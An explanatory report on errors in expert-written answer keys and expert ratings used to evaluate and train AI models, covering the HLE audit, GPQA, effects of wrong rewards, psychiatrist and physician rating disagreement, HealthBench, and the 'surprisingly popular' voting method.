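Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked the whole exam (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). Outside specialists judged each question, answer and rationale, while several AI models attempted each question eight times. A question passed only if there was positive evidence that both its wording and its answer were sound. If a faulty question seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, AI models suggested others, and another group of experts made the final choice.

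They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the corrections changed only the rationale, which isn't used in marking, so these counts don't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

The models' test scores allow a better estimate of the share of text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2's score rose 38 points on those questions, from 14% to 52%, and 10 points on all text-only questions. If the model did equally well on the unchanged questions both times, the changed ones made up about 26% of all text-only questions (10/38). The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for two more.

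That figure covers badly worded questions as well as wrong answers, so it is compatible with the organisers' 15.4%. The gains in score are less impressive than they look, because the models helped to identify suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Some corrections may therefore have moved the key towards the models' answers, although experts made the final decisions.

Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults into 19 types: five for the question, ten for the rationale and four for the answer. The table shows the most common fault in the questions they corrected and how many of the answer faults were plain errors. The other answer faults were incomplete or ambiguous answers and mistakes in notation.

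| Subject | Most common fault in the question | Share of question faults | Share of answer faults that were plain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Notation that changed the meaning | 40% | 89% |
| Physics | Ambiguous or contradictory wording | 57% | 80% |
| Chemistry | Notation that changed the meaning | 57% | About 70% |
| Biology and medicine | A false factual premise | 33% | 97% |
| Computer science | Notation that changed the meaning | 95% | 78% |

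The errors in biology and medicine most resemble those a misconception would cause. A third of the faulty questions rested on a false statement of fact, and nearly all the faulty answers were simply wrong. But few questions in these subjects were faulty. Even among those that failed the first check, more than 92% had sound wording.

In physics, engineering and the humanities, the experts remained uncertain about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers that had failed the first check. A developer who hired the same experts to write an answer key would presumably have received a definite answer to every question, with no sign of which ones were doubtful.

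### Why a hard exam collects wrong keys

Specialists probably get fewer than 15% of their own questions wrong. The entry rule increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail, which helps the question qualify.

Suppose specialists submit 2,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong answer keys, and models "fail" 95% of those and 20% of the rest.

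| | Submitted | Models "fail" | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Correct key | 1,900 | 20% | 380 |

The organisers would keep 475 questions, and 95 of them, or 20%, would have wrong answer keys. That is four times the question writers' original error rate, even though no one would have made any new mistakes.

The assumption that models fail 20% of sound questions is realistic for HLE. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 of those questions stumped the models. The 5% figure is invented because nobody audited the rejected questions.

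If careful reviewers caught half of the wrong keys in the example, the share of wrong keys in the final exam would fall to 11%. But the rule works worse as models improve. If models failed only 5% of the questions with correct keys, the rule would keep 95 of those along with the 95 that have wrong keys, and half of the exam's keys would be wrong.

Developers can run into the same problem when they choose training questions that the current model always gets wrong because those seem to offer it the most to learn. A disproportionate number of these questions will have faulty answer keys.

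### Individual slips and shared beliefs

Most of the known errors in HLE look like individual slips. One medical question described a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The answer key gave the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues corrected this to the midbrain, where the nerve originates, and a neurologist would probably accept the correction.

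A computing question is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question asked what share of its own draft a model would accept. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics processors round numbers differently when drafting and checking. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. An engineer who had seen these rounding errors could reasonably prefer the original answer.

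In both cases other experts rejected the answer, so the whole profession did not share the question writer's view. HLE's answer keys were vulnerable because each began as one person's answer, and the reviewers had little time to work out the answer themselves. More independent experts would remove most errors of this kind.

The audits could hardly have detected false beliefs shared across a field, because reviewers who held the same belief would have approved the answer, and FutureHouse's agent would have found papers to support it. The entry rule also tends to exclude questions whose answer keys reflect such beliefs. Models learn from the field's textbooks and articles, so they would often give the same false answer as the key, and the organisers would reject the question as too easy. The audits are therefore strong evidence that expert-written keys contain many slips, but they provide almost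 no evidence about how many field-wide false beliefs experts hold.

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, had stricter checks. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Two other specialists in the subject tried to answer each question, and its writer could revise it after the first gave feedback. Specialists in other fields then tried it with unrestricted web access, spending more than half an hour on average.

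The specialists chose the keyed answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%, when guessing would have given 25%. This is unusually direct evidence that time, general ability and a search engine cannot always replace training in the subject. It weakens the case that ordinary raters with good tools could do most of an expert's work, at least for questions this hard. The specialists also missed 35% of the questions, although their score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards.

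Asking specialists to answer a question tests its answer key much better than asking them to read the rationale. Suppose a developer keeps only questions on which two specialists independently choose the keyed answer. Each specialist chooses it 80% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is the question writer's slip. If 5% of the original keys are wrong, fewer than one in 1,000 of the kept questions will have a wrong key. But if the wrong keys reflect a misconception the specialists share, each specialist will choose those answers 80% of the time too, and 5% of the kept questions will still have wrong keys.

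The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a rare case in which a whole field relied on something that turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have at most three terms. The computer scientist Ryan Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, defines ETH as the claim that, for some ε above zero, 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(εn) steps. Impagliazzo and Paturi formulated it in 1999, and *Exponential time hypothesis* explains that it implied many known algorithms were close to the best possible. In October 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had refuted it with an algorithm that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, which is fewer than 2^(εn) for any ε above zero once n is large enough. Before then, no panel of experts could have corrected an exam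 key that took ETH for granted. But specialists had always called it a hypothesis, and the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* says it will discuss what would follow if it were false as well as if it were true. In a 2018 essay, Williams gave a 20% chance that P = NP, which would have made ETH false, so he cannot consistently have been more than 80% sure of ETH. At least one colleague thought he was much too doubtful that P ≠ NP. An exam key that relied on ETH has become wrong only if it left out the words "assuming ETH".

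### What wrong keys do to a model

Nobody appears to have compared a model trained on HLE's original keys with one trained on the corrected keys. Zhu and Kang ran a similar experiment with other questions. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked one set of these supposedly wrong keys and found that at least 16% were right.

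After removing those, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the keys that really were wrong. Its accuracy on several mathematics tests was 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on correct keys. Smaller shares of wrong keys reduced accuracy less, by about 1.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong.

The wrong answer keys in this experiment were mistakes the same model had made earlier. The model matched them easily and received 149% more reward on average than with correct keys. This fits the expectation that a wrong key is most dangerous when it repeats an answer the model already tends to give.

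Zhu and Kang also tested the effects of errors that people had made. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated ordinary questions into database queries, and found that 372 of them (62%) needed correcting. They trained five models on both the original and corrected versions, and training on the original lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1%. The researchers measured both the errors in the human labels and their effect on models, but did not ask why the annotators had made the errors.

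Other researchers are less worried about errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports the view that they mainly affect how fast a model learns, as long as the rewards are still informative on balance. The disagreement may partly depend on whether the errors resemble one another.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, used a small model's answers to mathematics questions to calculate how one step of training would change the model if all the rewards were correct. Then they made some of the rewards wrong and compared the direction of the change. They chose the errors either at random or by a single rule based on length, which marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

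In the table, 1 means training would push the model in the correct direction, 0 means it would push the model in an unrelated direction, and a negative number means it would push the model away from the correct direction. The values are estimates, so they can be slightly above 1.

| Share of rewards that were wrong | Random errors | Errors that followed one rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
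| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors cancel out because each training step combines many questions. A question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so one wrong key had little influence even on its own question. If a share ε of the rewards is wrong at random, then on average

expected change = (1 − 2ε) × correct change

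When 20% of rewards are wrong, the model moves 60% as far in the right direction as it would if every reward were correct. Systematic errors push the model in a consistent wrong direction, so a larger batch of questions does not remove them, just as adding raters does not remove a misconception they share.

The length rule was artificial and affected every kind of question, whereas a profession's false belief would normally affect only the questions it bears on. Wilson and colleagues expect reliable answer keys to matter most in subjects with widely shared misconceptions, but they did not test any such subjects. Their comparison also covers only single training steps in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and small errors can build up over a long training run.

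If most wrong answer keys in an exam like HLE are unrelated mistakes, training on them would probably waste effort more than teach a particular falsehood. The losses with BIRD are a reason not to rely on this, perhaps because annotators repeatedly misread the same databases in the same way. A developer with a limited budget for checking keys should look first for groups of questions that depend on a single doubtful assumption, such as every kidney question whose answer used the race multiplier.

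## Physicians and psychiatrists rating chatbot answers

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Unlike exam questions, patients' questions rarely come with a single reference answer, and developers rely heavily on physicians' opinions to judge the replies. Physicians notice medical errors that lay people overlook, but they also disagree with one another, often with no independent standard for deciding who is right.

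### The same answers rated by lay people and doctors

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). The researchers classed 44% of these answers as low in accuracy. They then showed a selection to 96 people recruited online, without saying whether a doctor or the AI had written each answer.

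| Who wrote the answer | Lay raters who called it valid | Trust (1–5) | Willingness to follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The lay raters did not significantly distinguish the doctors' answers from the AI answers that physicians had doubted. The "low accuracy" label for those AI answers was loose, though, because an answer could receive it with one "yes" and three "maybes".

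The physicians who set this standard also knew that they were judging AI answers. When three of them later rated the doctors' answers, they scored the AI's answers significantly lower than those. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, saw no significant difference. Because the two groups were different people, knowing the source may not explain the whole gap, but developers would still be wise to hide the source from expert raters.

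*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with newer models. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the same 90 answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians rated the three models differently, while the lay people viewed all three favourably. Some of this contrast may come from the questions, because the physicians rated qualities such as medical accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated how trustworthy, clear and practical the answers were.

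Patients were sometimes less trusting in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, where a panel of them judged replies to messages from people with cancer. They trusted the chatbot's replies about as much as the physicians' when the message asked for general information. When the message called for a medical decision, 49% of their ratings described the chatbot's reply as not trustworthy or only slightly so, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies. They also found the chatbot's replies to these messages less complete, so they may have reacted to missing detail without recognising anything false.

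Medical knowledge may matter less for choosing the better of two answers than for finding factual errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged 70 pairs of answers about medicines, with one answer in each pair by a physician and the other by a chatbot. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.94 for preference and only 0.49 for errors.

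If a developer had collected only preferences, the beginner's labels would have nearly matched the expert's and cost much less. They would also have looked extremely reliable, even though the three evaluators disagreed about which answers contained errors.

Doctors and lay people both like warm answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled ratings from patients, clinicians and others, and found that AI answers seemed more empathetic than physicians' by about one standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, the AI answer would seem more empathetic in about 76% of random AI-physician pairs. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports that chatbots' answers had more validation, clearer structure and more praise for seeking help. These qualities may benefit patients, but they can sway raters' overall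 preference without making the advice more accurate.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Replies to a distressed person are harder to check than facts about a medicine. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree about such replies. The researchers wrote messages describing problems like suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying the severity of each problem and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each generated 90 answers.

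Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together learning the rating scales and discussing practice cases. They then independently scored all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each answer.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are excellent.

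| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Gap between highest and lowest rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 1.69 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 0.82 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.50 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 1.24 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.73 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.69 |
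| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.40 |

Averaging more raters raises the ICC according to a standard formula, in which r is the figure for one rater:

ICC of n raters = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A developer would need about 12 psychiatrists for correctness and 32 for boundaries to reach 0.75. This would give a stable measure of what psychiatrists think as a group, but the group could still be wrong.

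The similarity of the answers probably lowered these figures, because ICC falls when the answers being rated differ little. The psychiatrists' average harm ratings ranged from 3.9 to 4.8, so they considered most answers fairly safe. The same three psychiatrists would probably have had a higher ICC on a mixture of excellent and dangerous answers. Any two of them gave the same rating about a third of the time.

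Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of each answer lay from their mean. The average distance was 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. They emphasise suicide and self-harm, but the raters disagreed just as much about answers on hallucinations. The gap of 0.14 between suicide and ADHD is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Still, these psychiatrists agreed less about suicide and self-harm than about ADHD, although a developer would hope for the most agreement where a bad answer could lead to a death.

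### The dispute over boundaries

The boundaries factor covers how clearly an answer explains the AI's limits and when it recommends professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A rated 4.

Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one psychiatrist scoring answers high when the others scored them low, but the small positive ICC suggests otherwise. Alpha also falls when raters use different parts of the scale, so rater C's nearly constant score could make it negative even if C didn't tend to rank the answers in the opposite order.

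A reward model fitted to comparisons learns only from differences between scores, so a psychiatrist who is equally strict with every answer would not affect it. But C gave so many answers the same score on boundaries that about 85% of random pairs would have been ties. Strictness does more damage when different psychiatrists rate different answers, because an answer can then outscore another just by having a more lenient rater.

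In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities:

- Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and did not penalise safe answers for missing a chance to do more. A's average rating was 4.19, the highest of the three.
- Psychiatrist B asked whether the user would go on to seek help. A safe answer so cold that the user closed the chat was a failure. B's average was 3.76.
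- Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot often cannot know. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. C's average was 3.64.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies and that more training would not make them converge. The interviews support this, but only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't distinguish an outlook from a personal habit. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study also didn't measure how consistent each one was.

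C's harm scores also fit the account poorly. They were the highest, and the paper takes this to mean that C saw the most danger. But in the published rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, which would make C the most lenient of the three on harm.

The rubric may have contributed to the split over boundaries too. It requires a clear statement of the AI's role for a 4, and describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that never mentions being an AI but doesn't overstep fits neither description. C may have taken the disclaimer wording literally, while A gave credit for restraint. Asking separately whether an answer identifies itself as AI and whether it oversteps would settle those two points, but whether every answer needs a disclaimer would still be a matter of judgment.

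### Disagreement and shared error

Raters who give incompatible verdicts, as when A thinks a reminder is unnecessary and C thinks it essential, cannot all be making the same mistake about the point in dispute. The developer can also see from their disagreement that there is a problem, whereas the clinicians' agreement about unusual eyes in patients' drawings gave no sign of one.

But the psychiatrists could still share errors on other points. Two of them might rate an answer 3 and 5 because they disagree about its tone, while both overlook the same false statement about a drug. Even perfect agreement about suicide would not show that they were right, because, as psychiatrist A pointed out, their profession predicts suicide only slightly better than chance.

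Averaging the ratings makes the disagreement harder to see. When psychiatrist A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3. The rubric defines 3 as a partial disclaimer with slightly too much direction, a description neither psychiatrist chose.

A compromise can be reasonable. If one psychiatrist wants a reply about suicidal thoughts to give a crisis line immediately and another wants it to keep the person talking, a reply that does both might satisfy them. But an average rating of 3 can mean either that both gave the answer a 3 because they find it acceptable, or that one gave it a 5 because they think it's excellent and the other gave it a 1 because they think it's dangerous.

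If a developer hired only one of the psychiatrists, the labels would look more consistent than the three sets together, but they would reflect only one outlook. With A alone, the developer would probably conclude that most of these answers were good, and with C alone, that nearly all of them failed on boundaries.

Discussion helped retina specialists see signs of disease that a colleague had noticed, but Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would help experts agree on chatbot answers, because someone would have to give up a defensible view. They recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start, keeping ratings from different outlooks separate, and sending the most disputed kinds of answer for human review. If the dispute is about what users should want from a chatbot, patients' views also deserve consideration.

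The study shows that qualified experts can disagree in this way, but it had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it cannot show how common each outlook is. Jafari and colleagues call for other panels to repeat the work.

### How HealthBench turns doctors' judgments into scores

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, draws on many more doctors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped create 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria. Each criterion describes something an answer should do or avoid and is worth −10 to +10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

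Suppose an answer about chest pain can earn 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for asking about other symptoms, but loses 8 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that does all three scores 7 out of 15, or 47%. If another criterion gave 10 points for a clear explanation, the same answer could reach 68% while still recommending the unsafe drug. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, limits how much points earned elsewhere can offset such an error by requiring an answer to satisfy a set of criteria together.

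To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 yes-or-no judgments from physicians about whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had only two graders. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians' disagreement was only about a third lower than chance.

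Consistent differences between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in these judgments, whereas Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists differed greatly. These results may be compatible, because the 2.4% measures only whether a physician was generally strict or lenient and would not fully capture an outlook that affected certain cases. The HealthBench physicians also answered narrower questions. Specific criteria probably reduce the effect of a grader's outlook, but whoever writes the criteria then chooses which outlook they reflect.

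Missing information was a clearer source of disagreement. When a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed only 13.4% of the time. Physicians can evidently agree on how to grade an answer without knowing the medical truth. Some criteria may have covered only whether the answer admitted uncertainty, which is easy to agree on.

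These checks cover only 34 general criteria, which more than one physician had approved. Most of the 48,000 criteria apply to one conversation each, so the agreement figures are not evidence that those criteria are correct.

### Models that outscore the physicians

OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers. In its September 2024 tests, physicians' unaided answers scored lowest, but physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. OpenAI noted that physicians don't normally write chat-style replies.

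HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench based on clinicians' own questions, was a fairer test of physicians. They answered questions in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports. They scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version with medical search tools. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8.

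OpenAI built the test and had an interest in the result. But it deliberately included more of the hardest conversations, and about a third of the examples came from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses. Both should have made the test harder for models.

Physicians can do worse than a model on criteria that physicians wrote because a good answer is easier to recognise than to write, and a list of criteria can include points that one doctor forgets. The models' higher scores are good evidence that their answers leave out fewer of the things physicians value. The scores don't show that the answers contain fewer of physicians' false beliefs, since criteria can reward those too. Criteria from 2019, for example, might have rewarded the kidney multiplier.

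OpenAI's June 2026 results draw on physicians' comparisons of answers as well as written criteria. Across 3,500 reviews, a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of physicians who again had unlimited time and web access. The panel also found that the model less often missed warning signs, failed to ask for necessary context or ignored local healthcare conditions. The model's manner may have raised its overall ratings, but missing a warning sign is a more specific failure.

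### Opinion, guidelines and patient outcomes

In a 2025 critique, Mutisya and colleagues in Kenya objected that HealthBench relies on expert opinion where stronger evidence exists. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), they also complained that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases and makes Western assumptions about care. They proposed an alternative using clinical guidelines, but did not test it. *GAPS* (2025) similarly objects that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its own criteria from guidelines that grade the evidence for each recommendation.

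OpenAI does not appear to have published a direct reply. Its work with physicians in many countries and its later attention to local conditions partly address the regional complaint, though involving doctors from a country does not guarantee that the criteria suit patients there. Researchers have also adapted the test. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a clinician-reviewed Japanese version, and *ClinConsensus* uses cases written for Chinese healthcare.

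Guidelines also vary by region. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a benchmark built from BMJ Best Practice, a medical reference work. It includes 82 topics with separate American and international editions. Both editions come from one publisher and mainly reflect wealthy countries, so replacing opinions with guidelines would not by itself fix the neglect of tropical medicine.

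Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, argue that guidelines are also the wrong final standard. They examined HealthBench Professional and found that about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts and decisions came directly from a guideline or similar document. This weakens the claim that such tests contain only personal opinion. But doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, so physicians writing criteria may be deferring to documents instead of adding what they have learned from patients.

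Some departures from guidelines are mistakes, but others help the patient. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. Her doctor recognised that one of her heart drugs was causing the swelling, stopped it, and reduced the dose of her water tablet, which another doctor might have increased. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that follows guidelines, recommended increasing it. The doctor's plan worked, but one case cannot show how the patient would have done on the higher dose.

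Agreement among raters reveals little about their accuracy. In 5,105 HealthBench cases, two clinicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer was factually accurate, and all three agreed in 66.2% of them. If they were right whenever they all agreed, GPT-4.1's true accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, depending on who was right in the remaining cases. The clinicians' average accuracy would be about 88% if GPT-4.1's were 66.2%, and 78.5% if GPT-4.1's were 100%.

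Even the lower limits depend on unanimous verdicts being correct, which they would not be if the clinicians and the model shared a false belief. Kaul and Khurshid therefore want developers to train models on patient records and test them in randomised trials. They accept that trials can be flawed and records hard to obtain, and they would keep human judges for qualities such as empathy.

### What physicians can still correct

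Physicians can still notice what an answer leaves out. A patient reading about a drug's benefits cannot tell that the answer left out a dangerous interaction. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared an AI judge with clinicians on this kind of omission. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. Comparing only the verdicts would have missed most of these differences. The comparison does not show whose reasons were better, but a second list of possible omissions from clinicians is useful even if the model's own list is good.

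AI judges do not yet match physicians' ratings on every criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a study of real cases in which more than 400 physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It also describes a study in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Developers can use this evidence to decide which criteria still need a physician, though a mismatch alone does not mean the AI judge was wrong.

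Correcting whole answers becomes harder as the answers improve. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tested 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. At that rate, 40 out of 10,000 answers would be bad. If a reviewer caught all 40 but also wrongly objected to 1% of the good answers, or about 100, most of the corrections would be mistakes, and training on them could make the model worse.

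The 99.6% figure is based on physicians' opinions, so it does not account for errors they failed to recognise. OpenAI's physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and their feedback becomes criteria for evaluating models. Asking them to explain each objection and cite evidence would make mistaken ones easier to catch before they became criteria. Physicians could also use these explanations to record things that a model cannot learn from guidelines, such as a drug that their local hospital does not stock or a side effect they have seen in their own patients.

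## Two proposals for catching errors that most raters share

If nine physicians approve an answer and a tenth objects, a developer who counts votes will ignore the objection, even if only the tenth has read the latest research. Two proposals address this problem without an answer key. One is a voting method that can let a well-informed minority win. The other is a method for supervising AI systems that should still work when people are consistently wrong about a small share of questions.

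### Votes compared with predictions

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person to answer a question and predict how other people will answer it. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 65% of raters say a claim is true, but on average they expected 75% to say so. "False" received 35% of the votes against an expected 25%, so it wins, even though it lost the ordinary vote by almost two to one.

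The researchers' main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also predict many yes votes, because they realise that many others will get it wrong. Both groups predict a high share of yes votes, and the actual share is lower than they predict.

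Prelec and colleagues explain the logic with two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 90% of people would say yes. In the actual world, only 60% do, because some people know that the capital is Harrisburg. If people know both percentages but not which world they are in, their predictions of the share who say yes will fall between 60% and 90%. The actual 60% is below the average prediction, so the method selects "no". A majority vote would select "yes" in both worlds.

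Asking raters how confident they are would not solve the problem either. The researchers constructed two questions on which ideally rational people would cast the same votes with the same confidence, even though the correct answers differ. One of them is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
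| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions separate the two questions.

### Dermatologists and art dealers

Across 490 questions on several subjects, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. In one of the studies, 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years' experience judged from photographs whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, and predicted how other dermatologists' opinions would divide. Every lesion had been biopsied, so the correct answers did not depend on the dermatologists' opinions.

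The surprisingly popular diagnoses agreed with the biopsies better than the majority diagnoses did, after allowing for chance. This is weak evidence by itself, because the study used only 80 photographs and each dermatologist saw 60 of them. In the researchers' simulations, a study with 50 questions and 30 people showed a statistically significant advantage only 40% of the time.

The art study is a clearer case of experts making the same error. Twenty art professionals, mostly gallery managers, estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so a low guess is sensible for an unfamiliar work. But each professional allowed for this separately, so the vote in effect counted the rarity of expensive works twenty times. The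 surprisingly popular method corrected the bias by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

The method also removed the bias among 20 graduate students who had never taken an art course, but it could not make up for their lack of expertise. Only five of the students could reliably tell expensive works from cheap ones, compared with 14 of the professionals.

The method may help crowdworkers less than experts. It cut errors by 48% on questions about state capitals answered by students and other members of two universities, but by only 14% on trivia questions answered by workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers' average prediction of how others would answer was close to an even split on 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon points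 out that if people have no idea what others think and predict 50%, the method selects the majority's answer.

### When the surprising answer is wrong

A surprisingly popular vote can only find knowledge that someone in the group already has. For example, it could not expose an error in the Exponential Time Hypothesis before someone knew how to refute it. Prelec and colleagues accept that the answer best supported by the available evidence may still be wrong.

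The method can also go wrong when most raters are right. In each of the invented cases below, nine in ten experts choose the same answer, but their predictions differ.

| The majority's answer | Agreement the majority expects | Agreement the minority expects | Average prediction | Actual agreement | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, and the minority knows better | 97% | 90% | 96.3% | 90% | Minority, correctly |
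| True, and the minority makes a well-known mistake | 85% | 40% | 80.5% | 90% | Majority, correctly |
| True, and the minority clicked carelessly | 97% | 97% | 97% | 90% | Minority, wrongly |

In the last row, the experts expected almost complete agreement and did not allow for careless clicks. A developer who replaced every majority verdict with the surprisingly popular one could therefore introduce errors on the easiest questions. It would be safer to treat a surprising result as a reason to check the evidence.

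The developer must also recruit someone who doesn't share the error. If the only people who doubted the kidney multiplier were students and activists, a panel of senior specialists would have cast no dissenting votes.

### Trials with AI feedback

No published study appears to have tried the method with people rating AI answers. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists pooling raters' judgments as an open problem. The method would fit the usual annotation tasks, since a developer need only add a question about how other raters will choose. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, by Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, extends it to rankings, which would cover tasks where raters put several answers in order.

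In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried the method with language models as the voters, using UltraFeedback, a dataset for fine-tuning language models. They inferred each model's expectations from patterns in the answers instead of asking for predictions. They argue that majority voting should do at least as well in this setting, because capable models have less of the shared bias that the method corrects. But their main proof assumes that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, which leaves out shared misconceptions. They also extend the proof to a more general case.

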